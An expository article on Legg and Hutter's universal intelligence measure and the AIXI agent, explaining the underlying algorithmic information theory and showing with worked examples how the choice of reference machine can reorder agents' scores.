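# Legg–Hutter universal intelligence and its dependence on the reference machine

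## Agents, environments and program length

Universal intelligence is a score for agents that adds up the reward an agent can expect in every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments given more weight. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), building on Hutter's earlier work on an idealised agent named AIXI. They count an environment as simple if it has a short program, and the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, which theorists call the reference machine. How much the choice of reference machine matters has been a central question about the score ever since.

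The definition takes the agent, the environment and the notion of success from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. It takes the weights from algorithmic information theory, which measures objects by the length of the programs that produce them.

### Acting for reward

The agent and the environment take turns. In each cycle, the agent sends an action and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. Legg and Hutter let the environment move first, while *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) starts with the agent, but the order makes no difference.

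A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. A random policy gives each action a probability. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given the history. Both rules may depend on the whole history, not only the latest cycle. The set-up doesn't specify how the agent works inside, so the agent can be a program, an animal or a person.

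Legg and Hutter use reward instead of building a goal into the agent because a built-in goal would tie each agent to one task, and explaining a new task in words requires an agent with language. Rewarding selected behaviour works without language, as in training a dog. The agent's aim is always to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns it, so setting a new task only requires writing a new environment.

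Their worked example is the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many will land heads: 0, 1 or 2. A correct guess wins both coins, a reward of 1 dollar, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The action is the guess, and the observation is the number of heads. If the coins are fair and the player guesses 1, the environment returns "one head, reward 1" with probability 1/2, and "no heads, reward 0" and "two heads, reward 0" with probability 1/4 each. Always guessing 1 is the best policy. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, the chances of 0, 1 and 2 heads become 0.01, 0.18 and 0.81, and the best policy is to guess 2. Guessing 2 is better than guessing 1 whenever each coin's chance of landing heads is above two thirds.

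### Value

To compare policies, we need to reduce each stream of rewards to a single number, and there is more than one reasonable way to do this. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle and keeps doing so. Another spends 80 cycles exploring, at 0.2 per cycle, and earns 1.0 per cycle from then on. The first agent is ahead after 100 cycles, with a total of 90 against 36, but the second is ahead after 1,000 cycles, with 936 against 900.

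The usual device is discounting. Pick a number γ between 0 and 1 and multiply the reward in cycle i by γ^i. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten cycles away counts as about 0.42, and the same reward a hundred cycles away counts as about 0.004. The value of policy π in environment μ is then the expected discounted total, divided by the largest total possible:

V(π, μ) = E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …] / (γ + γ² + γ³ + …)

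The division keeps V between 0 and 1. In the example above, the explorer has the higher value only if γ exceeds about 0.998.

In the Two Coins Game with γ = 0.99, another policy learns from the tosses. It guesses 1 for ten rounds, then switches to 2 for good if at least 14 of the 20 tosses came up heads.

| Policy | Value with fair coins | Value with 90% heads |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
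| Always guess 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Count for ten rounds, then choose | 0.49 | 0.75 |

The learner is never the best of the three, because its ten rounds of counting lower its score and it sometimes misjudges fair coins. But it comes close to the best score in both environments, and neither fixed guess does.

Legg and Hutter were not happy with the discount factor γ because it fixes how far ahead an agent plans, and for any horizon some task needs a longer one. The effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ), so an agent with γ = 0.95 plans about 20 cycles ahead. A horizon of 5 is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter considered weighting the reward in cycle i by 1/i² instead, which makes the agent look ahead in proportion to its age. In the end they dropped discounting and required that the total reward an environment gives never exceed 1. Value is then the expected sum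 of rewards.

This rule still leaves a preference between early and late reward, but the environment now sets it. A Two Coins Game that pays a full dollar every round exceeds the cap. A version that pays 0.01 × 0.99^(k−1) dollars in round k stays within it and gives exactly the values in the table. A version that pays 2^(−k) dollars also stays within it, but the first ten rounds account for more than 99.9% of the money, so learning is worth almost nothing. Leike and Hutter went back to discounting, allowing any sequence of non-negative weights with a finite sum.

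### Program length

There are infinitely many environments, so an average over them cannot give each the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the four numbers equally well and continues with 58. Expressing the preference for 10 mathematically requires a measure of simplicity that applies to everything.

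The measure is defined using Turing machines, the idealised computers with unlimited memory that Alan Turing described in 1936. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine when given a description of that machine as part of its input. An ordinary computer running an interpreter for a programming language does the same thing. There are infinitely many universal machines because there are infinitely many ways to encode the descriptions.

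One universal machine, U, is fixed as the reference machine. Its programs are strings of bits and must be prefix-free, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another. U can therefore tell where a program ends without a special end marker. If U's input bits are chosen by fair coin flips, the probability that they begin with a particular program p is 2^(−length of p). Since no program begins another, a sequence of flips can begin with at most one program, so these probabilities sum to at most 1. This result, Kraft's inequality, allows program lengths to define probabilities.

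The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A typical string of coin flips has no description much shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs to produce most strings. Fewer than one string in 500 of any given length has a program at least ten bits shorter.

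No program can compute K. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. That program is a description of the string, and apart from the routine for K it needs only a few extra lines and the number one billion. If the routine is well under a billion bits long, the string has a description shorter than its own complexity, which is a contradiction. Otherwise, a larger number gives the same contradiction. One can still approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest that has printed x so far. The estimate eventually reaches K(x), but in general there is no way to tell when it has.

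K also depends on U, and the invariance theorem limits how much. Let U′ be another universal machine. Because U′ is universal, there is an interpreter q, a fixed string of bits that makes U′ behave like U: given q followed by p, U′ prints whatever U prints on p. Now take the shortest program for x on U and put q in front of it. The result is a program for x on U′, so

K′(x) ≤ K(x) + length of q.

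If we exchange the machines, the same argument shows that K(x) is at most K′(x) plus the length of an interpreter in the other direction. Let c be the length of the longer interpreter. Then K(x) and K′(x) differ by at most c for every string x, and c depends only on the two machines.

The constant in the invariance theorem can be very large, although Legg and Hutter write that it will be small for reasonable machines. Given a string x of a million random bits, one can build a machine that prints x when its program starts with 0 and otherwise runs the rest of the program on U. This machine is universal, x has complexity 1 on it, and every other string's complexity is at most one bit higher than on U. The theorem still holds, but with a constant of about a million. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) treats such machines as a philosophical nuisance, since one must already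 know x to design one. The philosopher of science Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, is more concerned, and points out that the complexities per bit on two fixed machines converge as strings get longer, but if the string is fixed first, the difference can be made arbitrarily large by the choice of machines.

### Weighting every environment at once

An environment is a rule, and if a program can compute the rule, the environment has a complexity too. Legg and Hutter number the computable environments and define the complexity of an environment μ, written K(μ), as the complexity of its number. Computable environments can involve chance. A short program can output the probability of each side of a fair coin, 1/2, even though no program can predict the tosses. An environment can also be highly complex without being difficult. If an intricate environment gives full reward whatever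 the agent does, every policy is optimal in it.

A universal prior gives every environment ν in the class a positive weight w(ν), with the weights summing to at most 1. The standard choice is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), so that each extra bit of program halves the weight. Kraft's inequality guarantees that the sum stays within bounds. The universal mixture ξ is the average of all environments under such a prior:

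ξ(observations and rewards | actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(observations and rewards | actions)

A second construction gives the same object up to a constant factor. The reference machine runs a program chosen by coin flips, with the agent's actions as further input, and each stream of observations and rewards is assigned the probability that the machine outputs it. Coin flips are more likely to produce a given short program than a given longer one, so the preference for simplicity doesn't have to be added separately.

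For example, a mixture ξ might give the fair coins and the 90% coins a weight of 1/2 each. After one round with two heads, the weight on the biased coins rises from 0.50 to 0.76, and after three such rounds to 0.97. Each environment's weight grows or shrinks according to how well it predicted the data. Because ξ is itself an environment, policies have values in it, and before the first round these are the weighted averages of their values in the two parts. Using the values in the table, the averages are 0.34 for always guessing 1, 0.53 for always guessing 2, and 0.62 for the learner. With γ = 0.95, the learner's ten rounds of counting reduce its value more, and it falls to 0.52, just below always guessing 2.

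The full mixture, taken over all computable environments, falls outside the class it averages over. The reason goes back to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable method for predicting bits, one can build a sequence by repeatedly computing the probability the method gives each possible next bit and writing down a bit to which it gave at most 1/2. This sequence is computable, but the method never learns it. The mixture does learn every computable sequence, so it cannot be computable. Leike and Hutter therefore use a wider class of environments, whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, though there may be no way to compute how close the approximation is. The probabilities in such an environment may sum to less than 1. The missing part can be read as a chance that the environment ends, though Leike and Hutter regard it mainly as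 a technical device. If the weights can also be approximated from below, the mixture ξ over this wider class belongs to it.

The wider class does not make ξ usable in practice. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) stresses that none of these priors is computable, even after one chooses a machine. Sterkenburg adds that the predictions, which are ratios of ξ's probabilities, are even harder to approximate. A program can produce estimates that converge on them, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

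### Predicting a sequence

Solomonoff devised his mixture in 1964 for a simpler problem than acting, which is to guess the next bit of a sequence that arrives one bit at a time. The theory's strongest result is for this problem. If the sequence is computable, like the binary digits of π, and the shortest program that prints it forever has length K, then a predictor that always guesses the bit ξ makes more likely will make at most K errors. Coin flips produce that program with probability 2^(−K), so ξ gives every opening segment of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K). Whenever the predictor is wrong, ξ had given the true bit a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability of the sequence so far drops by at least half. That probability starts no higher than 1 and never falls below 2^(−K), so it can halve at most K times.

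*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, by Hutter, proves a more general theorem that also covers random sources. For a computable sequence, the theorem gives a slightly looser limit, about 1.39 K plus a constant. For random sources, it compares ξ with a predictor that knows the true probabilities. Hutter illustrates this with a betting game that uses two dice, one with four black and two white faces and the other with the colours reversed. Each round, a dealer picks a die by some fixed rule, and the player stakes 3 dollars on a colour and gets back 5 if correct. A player who knew the rule would be wrong a third of the time and earn 33 cents a round on average. A player who guesses by ξ, without knowing the rule, can expect to be in profit after roughly 229 K rounds plus a constant, where K is the complexity of the dealer's whole set-up. If that complexity is 20 bits, this comes to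 about 4,600 rounds plus the constant.

The error bound and the invariance theorem together make prediction robust to the choice of machine. Changing the machine changes K by at most c, so it changes the limit on errors by at most c. If a program for the digits of π takes 1,000 bits on one machine, and an interpreter for that machine takes 500 bits on another, then a predictor built on the second machine makes at most 1,500 errors over the infinite sequence.

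The guarantee applies to totals, and it can leave many early guesses unconstrained. Leike and Hutter point out that if a machine has no program of m bits or fewer, the bound excludes nothing about the first m guesses. Predictors built on different machines can also disagree along the way. On computable sequences they all eventually converge on the correct bits, but Sterkenburg notes that for any two of them there are other sequences on which their predictions never converge.

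## 2000–2007: from the agent AIXI to a single score of intelligence

In 2000 Hutter used the universal mixture, until then a tool for prediction, to choose actions. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* begins with the observation that intelligence comes in degrees, from crystals and viruses through plants and apes to people. A theory could therefore offer at most an ordering of all systems by intelligence, and the top of that ordering, if it had one, would be the most intelligent system possible. Hutter proposed a candidate, the agent AIXI, whose name combines AI with the letter ξ. Later versions of the theory range from a two-page summary to a 300-page book published in 2005.

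### The AIXI formula

An agent that knows its environment can in principle compute its best action. It lists every action, every response the environment might give, every action it could take next, and so on to the end of its life. Then it works backwards from the last cycle, much as a chess program does. Decision theorists had known this procedure for decades. Agents usually don't know their environment, though, so Hutter ran the same procedure on the mixture ξ instead. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the result in one line. In cycle k of a life of m cycles, AIXI takes the action

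aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ{q} 2^(−length of q)

The braces show what each maximum or sum ranges over. The last sum covers every program q that makes the reference machine U respond to the actions a₁…aₘ with exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The rightmost sum in the formula runs over programs q, each a possible environment, and their weights add up to the probability that ξ assigns to one complete stream of observations and rewards. That stream includes the past, so the sum excludes any program that would have got an earlier cycle wrong. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs in this way. Random environments need no separate treatment, because a mixture of deterministic programs can reproduce any computable probability distribution.

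The bracket in the middle is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. To its left, the sums average over what the environment might send, and the maxima pick the best action. The sums and maxima alternate because the agent sees each response before it acts again.

A small example shows why the alternation matters. Suppose two cycles remain and only two programs fit the history. In the 10-bit program a hidden coin shows heads, and in the 11-bit program it shows tails. The shorter program has twice the weight, so heads has a probability of 2/3. In the first cycle the agent can rest, which earns 0.2, or peek at the coin, which earns nothing. In the second it guesses, and a correct guess earns 1. Resting and then guessing heads has an expected reward of 0.87. Peeking and then guessing correctly earns 1, so AIXI peeks. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance would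 gain nothing from peeking, so it would rest.

AIXI's choice also depends on the reference machine. If the two programs were 10 and 14 bits long on another machine, heads would have a probability of 0.94, resting would be worth 1.14, and AIXI would rest.

Hutter did not think this dependence important. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), he wrote that the agent depends slightly on the choice of machine, and that the only significant arbitrary choice is the horizon, meaning how far ahead the agent plans. The horizon can cause trouble. For example, an agent might have a job in which every run of s working days earns the right to s² days of holiday, and only holidays carry reward. If it lives 110 days, it does best to work for 10 days and then take 100 off. Repeatedly working two days and taking four off would give it only 72 days of holiday. But an agent that lives forever and plans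 without limit can always improve its prospects by working one more day first, so it never takes a holiday and its total reward is zero.

### The intelligence order relation

Hutter used ξ to define the ordering. A policy p is at least as intelligent as a policy p′ if, in every cycle and after every possible history, p's expected future reward in ξ is at least as high as that of p′. Some histories contain actions that p would never have taken. The comparison takes those actions as given and applies p from then on. AIXI maximises expected future reward in ξ after every history, so no policy ranks above it.

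Below the top, the relation leaves many pairs of agents unranked. One such pair is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a simple program that learns which of several buttons gives the most reward. Deep Blue's expected reward is higher after a history that looks like a chess game, while the simple program's is higher after a history of button pressing. To rank them, the relation would need one of them to do at least as well as the other after every history. Hutter asked how useful the relation would be for agents of middling intelligence.

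Comparing agents only at the start, before any history, removes this difficulty, because each agent then has a single expected reward in ξ and any two such numbers can be compared. Apart from the treatment of the horizon, that number is universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter derived from the order relation. Under the order relation, success after one history cannot make up for failure after another, whereas a single number allows gains in one environment to offset losses in another. Program lengths on the reference machine determine how much each environment counts.

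### From the informal definition to Υ

Legg and Hutter argued for the score using psychologists' definitions of human intelligence as well as AIXI. They found that most of the definitions describe an individual who deals with an outside situation, succeeds at something there, and copes with circumstances that no one could have fully anticipated. They condensed these common features into an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

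Legg and Hutter's definition does not mention reasoning, planning, memory or the other abilities that definitions of intelligence usually list. It treats intelligence as the effect of whatever abilities an agent has, which may include some that people lack. Legg and Hutter care more about the range of environments in which the agent can succeed. They point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

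Most of the informal definition translates directly into symbols. The agent is a policy π, and its ability to achieve goals is its value V(π, μ) in an environment μ. The goals are part of the environment. Legg and Hutter admit that this is a simplification, since the universe gives no rewards. They write that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. The agent must not control that system, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward, which they compare to people taking drugs.

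The wide range of environments becomes a set E, which contains every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. The universal intelligence of π is then

Υ(π) = Σ{μ in E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Each value lies between 0 and 1 and the weights sum to at most 1, so Υ also lies between 0 and 1.

**Computable environments.** The measure includes only these. A larger set would include environments with no finite description. No computer could run a test in them, and most would have no structure for an agent to learn. The restriction still leaves infinitely many environments, with no limit on their complexity. Legg and Hutter argue that no known physical law is incomputable in the relevant sense, in reply to the objection that the real universe may not be computable. Quantum computers may be faster than Turing machines at some tasks, but they can't compute anything a Turing machine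 couldn't compute with enough time. Even if the universe is incomputable, physics so far suggests that a computable approximation would be accurate over a huge range of situations, so an agent that coped with computable environments would probably cope with the universe too.

**Unequal weights.** Bruce Edmonds had argued that universal intelligence is impossible, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, by which all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same. Legg and Hutter correctly answer that their measure weights environments unequally. If every response from the environment were equally likely in every cycle, no action would be better than any other, and all agents would tie. Any difference between two agents' scores therefore comes from the unequal weights, which the reference machine determines.

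**Occam's razor.** Legg and Hutter want agents to gain, on average, from preferring simple explanations, even though this sometimes leads to disaster. In their example, a questioner points to each of twenty 10-dollar notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note by saying yes, and the questioner keeps it if the player says no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes every time. The player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer, given what the player knows, and think the survivor was just lucky.

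Counting the notes at stake shows how the weights produce this result. In the plain game, saying no to the thirteenth note loses one note. In the game where yes is fatal, saying no saves the seven notes that follow, but in the game where no is fatal, it loses eight. The two fatal games need longer programs than the plain one because each contains an exception. If the exceptions take equally many bits, the two games have equal weight and their effects nearly cancel, so the total favours yes. On a machine where the program for the game with the fatal yes was much shorter than the other two, the same calculation would favour no.

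Legg and Hutter distinguish complexity from difficulty, though the two might seem the same given the psychologist Linda Gottfredson's description of general intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity. They call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. Chess, for example, has short rules but no short recipe for playing well. They weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about how the world works, regardless of how complex the best way to act in it is. Some of the most heavily weighted environments are therefore trivial, but these add the same amount to every agent's score and so don't affect the ranking.

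### The 2007 ranking of agents

Legg and Hutter used a series of examples to show that Υ orders agents sensibly. They ranked an agent that acts at random lowest among agents that aren't trying to fail. It collects reward in environments that give reward regardless of what it does, but it never exploits a pattern.

Deep Blue also scores very low. It is excellent at chess, but chess is only one of infinitely many environments, and a fairly complex one. If the shortest program for chess has 1,000 bits on the reference machine, perfect play adds at most 2^(−1000) to the score. Small differences in performance in environments with short programs easily outweigh that.

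The next agent is a simple table learner, which records the average reward that followed each action for each observation. It takes the action with the best average 90% of the time and a random action the other 10%. Legg and Hutter argue that it scores higher than both the random agent and Deep Blue because almost every environment has some regularity that such an agent can use.

The alternating environment shows what this learner misses. There are two actions, up and down, and nothing to observe. In cycle k the agent earns 2^(−k) if its latest action differs from the one before, and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to alternate. The table learner cannot find it, because its table doesn't include its own previous action. A learner with a longer memory, whose table covers the last two actions, observations and rewards, can discover that switching pays. (Its table has to ignore the exact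 size of past rewards, which halves every cycle and would make nearly every entry new.)

Both learners consider only the next reward, which fails in the slide environment. In cycle k, an agent at the bottom of the slide can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4) or climb for no reward. An agent at the top slides down whatever it does and earns 2^(−k). Over two cycles, climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice. A short-sighted learner still rests, apart from the occasional random climb. An agent that maximises the sum of its next two estimated rewards will climb, and Legg and Hutter place it above the others.

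Legg and Hutter put AIXI at the top of the scale and left open where humans would rank. A person should manage very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing human senses. They wondered whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as humans.

The order is plausible, but Legg and Hutter did not prove it by adding up values over all environments, and their own examples suggest some caution. An agent can earn at most 0.25 in the alternating environment, because the first reward comes in cycle 3. The random agent switches half the time and earns 0.125 on average. The table learner averages only about 0.09 if it breaks ties at random, because after its first rewarded switch it settles on the action it switched to. In the slide environment the maximum is 0.17. The random agent averages 0.11 there, and an agent that rests 95% of the time only 0.04.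 So in both of these simple environments, acting at random earns more than the habits that the supposedly better agents fall into.

Part of the problem is that the rewards halve every cycle, so almost no reward is left by the time an agent has learned something. Rewards that shrank more slowly would illustrate the intended point better. A longer memory also generally has a drawback, since a bigger table takes longer to fill. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it is usually difficult to establish which of two more complex agents scores higher.

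### Why AIXI has the highest score

AIXI's place at the top, unlike the rest of the ranking, has a short proof. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier report on the same definition, give it in a single step by appealing to the linearity of V. Written out, the argument starts from the probability of a history h when π acts in μ. This is the product of two factors: π(h), the probability that the agent takes the actions in h, and μ(h), the probability that the environment gives the responses in h. If r(h) is the last reward in h, then

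V(π, μ) = Σ{h} r(h) · π(h) · μ(h)

where the sum covers histories of every length. Now put the mixture ξ = Σ{μ} 2^(−K(μ)) μ in the place of μ. Since no term is negative, we can add in any order, and

V(π, ξ) = Σ{h} r(h) · π(h) · Σ{μ} 2^(−K(μ)) μ(h) = Σ{μ} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ) = Υ(π)

An agent's universal intelligence Υ is therefore its value in one environment, the universal mixture ξ. The averages for the mixture of two coin games were a small example of this. AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest value in ξ, so it has the highest Υ.

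The proof requires the agent and the score to use the same ξ, and so the same reference machine. An AIXI built on one machine isn't guaranteed a top score on another. Even on a single machine, the mixtures can differ, because Hutter's formula weights deterministic programs by their length, while Υ weights probabilistic environments by 2^(−K). The two mixtures agree up to a constant factor, which is enough for the bounds on prediction errors but doesn't guarantee that exactly the same policy maximises value in both. The theorem holds exactly only if AIXI is the agent that maximises value in the mixture used by the score.

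### The optimality claims

AIXI's maximal Υ would mean little if it held only by definition, so Legg and Hutter also pointed to independent results about AIXI and wrote that it had many strong optimality properties. Hutter had been more guarded in 2003, when he said he expected universal optimality to hold and gave two examples of what no agent can achieve.

One example has two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action 0 leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and action 1 leads to hell, with a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has no safe first action, because each action leads to hell in one of the two. So no policy, including AIXI, can come close to the best possible reward in every environment.

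In the other example, only one of a very large number of actions ever earns reward. Suppose the correct action takes 20 bits to specify, so that there are about a million candidates. An agent can do no better than try them one by one, so in the worst case it fails about a million times. A predictor facing a computable sequence of the same complexity makes at most 20 errors, because it sees the right answer after every guess, while the agent learns only that its latest choice was wrong. For an environment of complexity K, the general limit on errors is therefore about 2^K for an agent, compared with about K for a predictor.

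Hutter showed that ξ's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history that the agent experiences. But they may still be wrong about actions the agent never takes, and AIXI relies on such predictions whenever it compares alternatives.

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every environment has a positive weight, so such a policy would have a higher value in ξ than AIXI, which by definition has the highest possible value. The argument works for any positive weights, and so for any reference machine. Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent. He also reported a stronger version, which rules out policies that make large gains in many environments and small losses in a few.

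Legg and Hutter's most ambitious claim was that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can do so at all. Their examples include prediction problems, choosing between slot machines with unknown odds, and a large family of environments in which no mistake is permanent. A policy is self-optimising in a class of environments if its average reward approaches the best possible in each of them. In Hutter's narrower account of the theorem, if some policy is self-optimising in a class, then so is the agent that maximises value in a mixture over that class. Each class thus has its own agent, which need not be AIXI. In 2012 Hutter accordingly credited the property to a variant of AIXI. Theorems by Leike and Hutter in 2015 undermined much of what remained of the original claim.

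### Should intelligence include efficiency?

AIXI is an odd standard for intelligence because it is not computable, so no one can build it. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, competes with all agents whose programs have at most l bits and take at most time t per cycle. It needs time of order t · 2^l per cycle. When l is only 100, 2^l is about 10^30.

Several researchers had included limited resources in their definitions of intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined it as the ability to use limited resources, including time, in the best way to achieve goals, and the AI researcher Pei Wang as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter consider such additions either superfluous or wrong. They argue that if limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent already faces them and the definition needn't mention them. If they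 are avoidable, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be strange to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't consider it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

Legg and Hutter took the same view of the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which converses by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. If the machine succeeds in a wide range of environments, how it does so doesn't affect its score.

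Legg and Hutter still thought efficiency was important, but they treated it as a separate quantity, the amount of intelligence an agent achieves per unit of computation. Υ does reflect how efficiently an agent learns from experience, since an agent that needs less experience to learn will collect more reward. Treating computational efficiency separately is consistent and suits a definition whose highest-scoring agent has unlimited computing power. However, we can't tell from Υ alone which of two designs would do better on the same hardware.

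### What Legg and Hutter conceded about the reference machine

Legg and Hutter removed the horizon, which Hutter had seen as the one significant arbitrary choice in AIXI, by requiring that total reward never exceed 1. Their measure still depended on the choice of reference machine, which they discussed under the heading "Unbiased", one of the properties they wanted a measure of intelligence to have. Designers of human intelligence tests have to decide how much logic, language and visual reasoning should count, and their culture influences the decision. Legg and Hutter wanted to base the weights on computation instead, because all proposed models of computation have turned out to have the same power and none belongs to a particular culture or species.

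They conceded that this did not remove the problem entirely. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine alters each K(μ) by at most c bits, so it alters each weight, and each agent's score, by at most a factor of 2^c. They wrote that this offers some protection, but that the relative intelligence of agents can still change. The protection is weak, since a 10-bit interpreter that adds at most 10 errors to the guarantee for prediction allows scores in Υ to change by up to a factor of 1,024 in either direction.

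Legg and Hutter mentioned two possible remedies. One was to admit only simple reference machines, for instance by limiting the number of internal states and symbols. The other was to identify the simplest universal machines by some objective criterion, as Markus Müller had tried to do in 2006. They added that no one had yet found an elegant solution, but a few lines later they described universal intelligence as free of any subjective criteria.

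Legg and Hutter expected that switching from one simple reference machine to another would, in practice, make little difference for highly intelligent agents that can handle environments of widely varying complexity. This is reasonable for an agent that does about equally well everywhere, because changing the weights in an average hardly matters if the numbers being averaged are similar. But Hutter's example of heaven and hell shows that no agent can do well everywhere. Whichever first action an agent takes, its score goes up or down when a new reference machine shifts weight between the two environments.

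In the 2006 report, Legg and Hutter warned that changing the reference machine could be significant for an agent less complex than the machine. In the 2007 paper they dropped this warning and wrote that the ordering of the simple agents, from the random one to the one that looks ahead, was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. They gave no calculation to support this, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard soon disputed it.

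## 2007–2009: why another reference machine can reorder the agents

The factor of 2^c that limits how far a new reference machine can change a score does not preserve the ranking of agents. Let c be the most by which any environment's complexity differs between two machines, U and U′. Each environment's weight on U′ is then at least 2^(−c) times its weight on U. Values are never negative, so adding up the environments gives

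Υ′(π) ≥ 2^(−c) · Υ(π),

and exchanging the machines gives Υ′(π) ≤ 2^c · Υ(π). With c = 10, an agent that scores 0.5 on U must score at least 0.0005 on U′. The upper limit is 512, which excludes nothing, because no score exceeds 1.

Changing the reference machine may lower one agent's score by a factor of 2^c and raise another's by the same factor. The inequalities therefore guarantee that two agents keep their order only if the higher score is more than 2^(2c) times the lower. With c = 10, that ratio must exceed a million, while the ratio between scores of 0.6 and 0.3 is only 2.

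A constant of 10 bits is large for the environments with the most weight in Υ, because their programs are the shortest and may be less than 10 bits long.

### Two agents that change places

Suppose one environment rewards only the action "left" and another rewards only "right". A correct action in round k receives a reward of 0.01 × 0.99^(k−1), so an agent that is always correct receives 1 in total. On U, the shortest program for the left-rewarding environment has 2 bits and the shortest for the right-rewarding one has 3, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/8.

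U′ is U with these two programs exchanged. It is still universal, because U can interpret itself using some longer program, and that program still works on U′. Only two environments change in complexity, each by one bit. The table gives the weighted reward that three agents collect from these two environments.

| Agent | On U | On U′ |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.2500 | 0.1250 |
| Always right | 0.1250 | 0.2500 |
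| Left first, then right if left didn't pay | 0.3738 | 0.3725 |

Suppose the first two agents each collect a weighted reward of 0.1 from all other environments combined. The agent that always goes left then scores 0.35 to the other's 0.225 on U, but trails by the same margin on U′.

The third agent's reward barely changes, as Legg and Hutter expected of highly capable agents, because it loses only one round to a wrong first guess. Changing the machine would still reverse its ranking against an otherwise identical agent that tries right first, although their scores differ only slightly.

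### Hibbard's machine

In their 2006 report, Legg and Hutter cited the invariance theorem and wrote that "we simply pick one universal Turing machine". Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that this freedom is too great. For any environment μ and any margin ε, however small, there is a reference machine on which every agent π satisfies

V(π, μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ)/2 + ε.

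On that machine, one environment fixes everyone's score to within ε.

The construction starts from any ordinary reference machine U₀ and a whole number n large enough that 2^(−n) is less than ε. The new machine runs μ when its program is the single bit 1. If the program starts with n + 1 zeros, the machine runs the rest on U₀. If the program starts with between 1 and n zeros followed by a 1, the machine runs forever and computes nothing.

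The new machine is universal, since n + 1 zeros serve as an interpreter for U₀. The environment μ has a complexity of 1 bit, so its weight is 1/2. A program for any other environment consists of the n + 1 zeros followed by a program for U₀. By Kraft's inequality, the weights of all these other environments sum to at most 2^(−(n+1)), so they add less than ε to any score.

Suppose μ is a game of chess that pays 1 for a win, and ε is 0.001. Then n = 10 is enough. If Deep Blue wins 90% of its games and the simple table learner never wins, Deep Blue scores between 0.45 and 0.451, and the table learner scores less than 0.001. This would reverse Legg and Hutter's ranking, which put the table learner above Deep Blue.

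The interpreter for U₀ on this machine is 11 bits long. The interpreter in the other direction is much longer, because U₀ needs a description of chess to imitate the new machine, and that might take 1,000 bits. If the favoured environment were as simple as the left-paying game, both interpreters could be fairly short. So a machine can distort the scores badly without being far from an ordinary one in the sense of the invariance theorem.

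Hibbard used the same construction to rank another agent above an AIXI built on an ordinary machine. The favoured environment contains a finite table of what AIXI would do in the first n cycles. In each of those cycles, it gives AIXI a reward of 0 and a rival a reward of 1. For example, with γ = 0.95, about 95% of the possible value comes from the first 60 cycles. If there are two actions and the observation never changes, the table can be a list of 60 bits, and the rival does the opposite of each entry. No program can compute AIXI's actions in general, but some program contains the right 60 bits. On the machine that favours this environment, the rival scores at least 0.47 and AIXI less than 0.03. An AIXI rebuilt on the new machine would again have the highest score.

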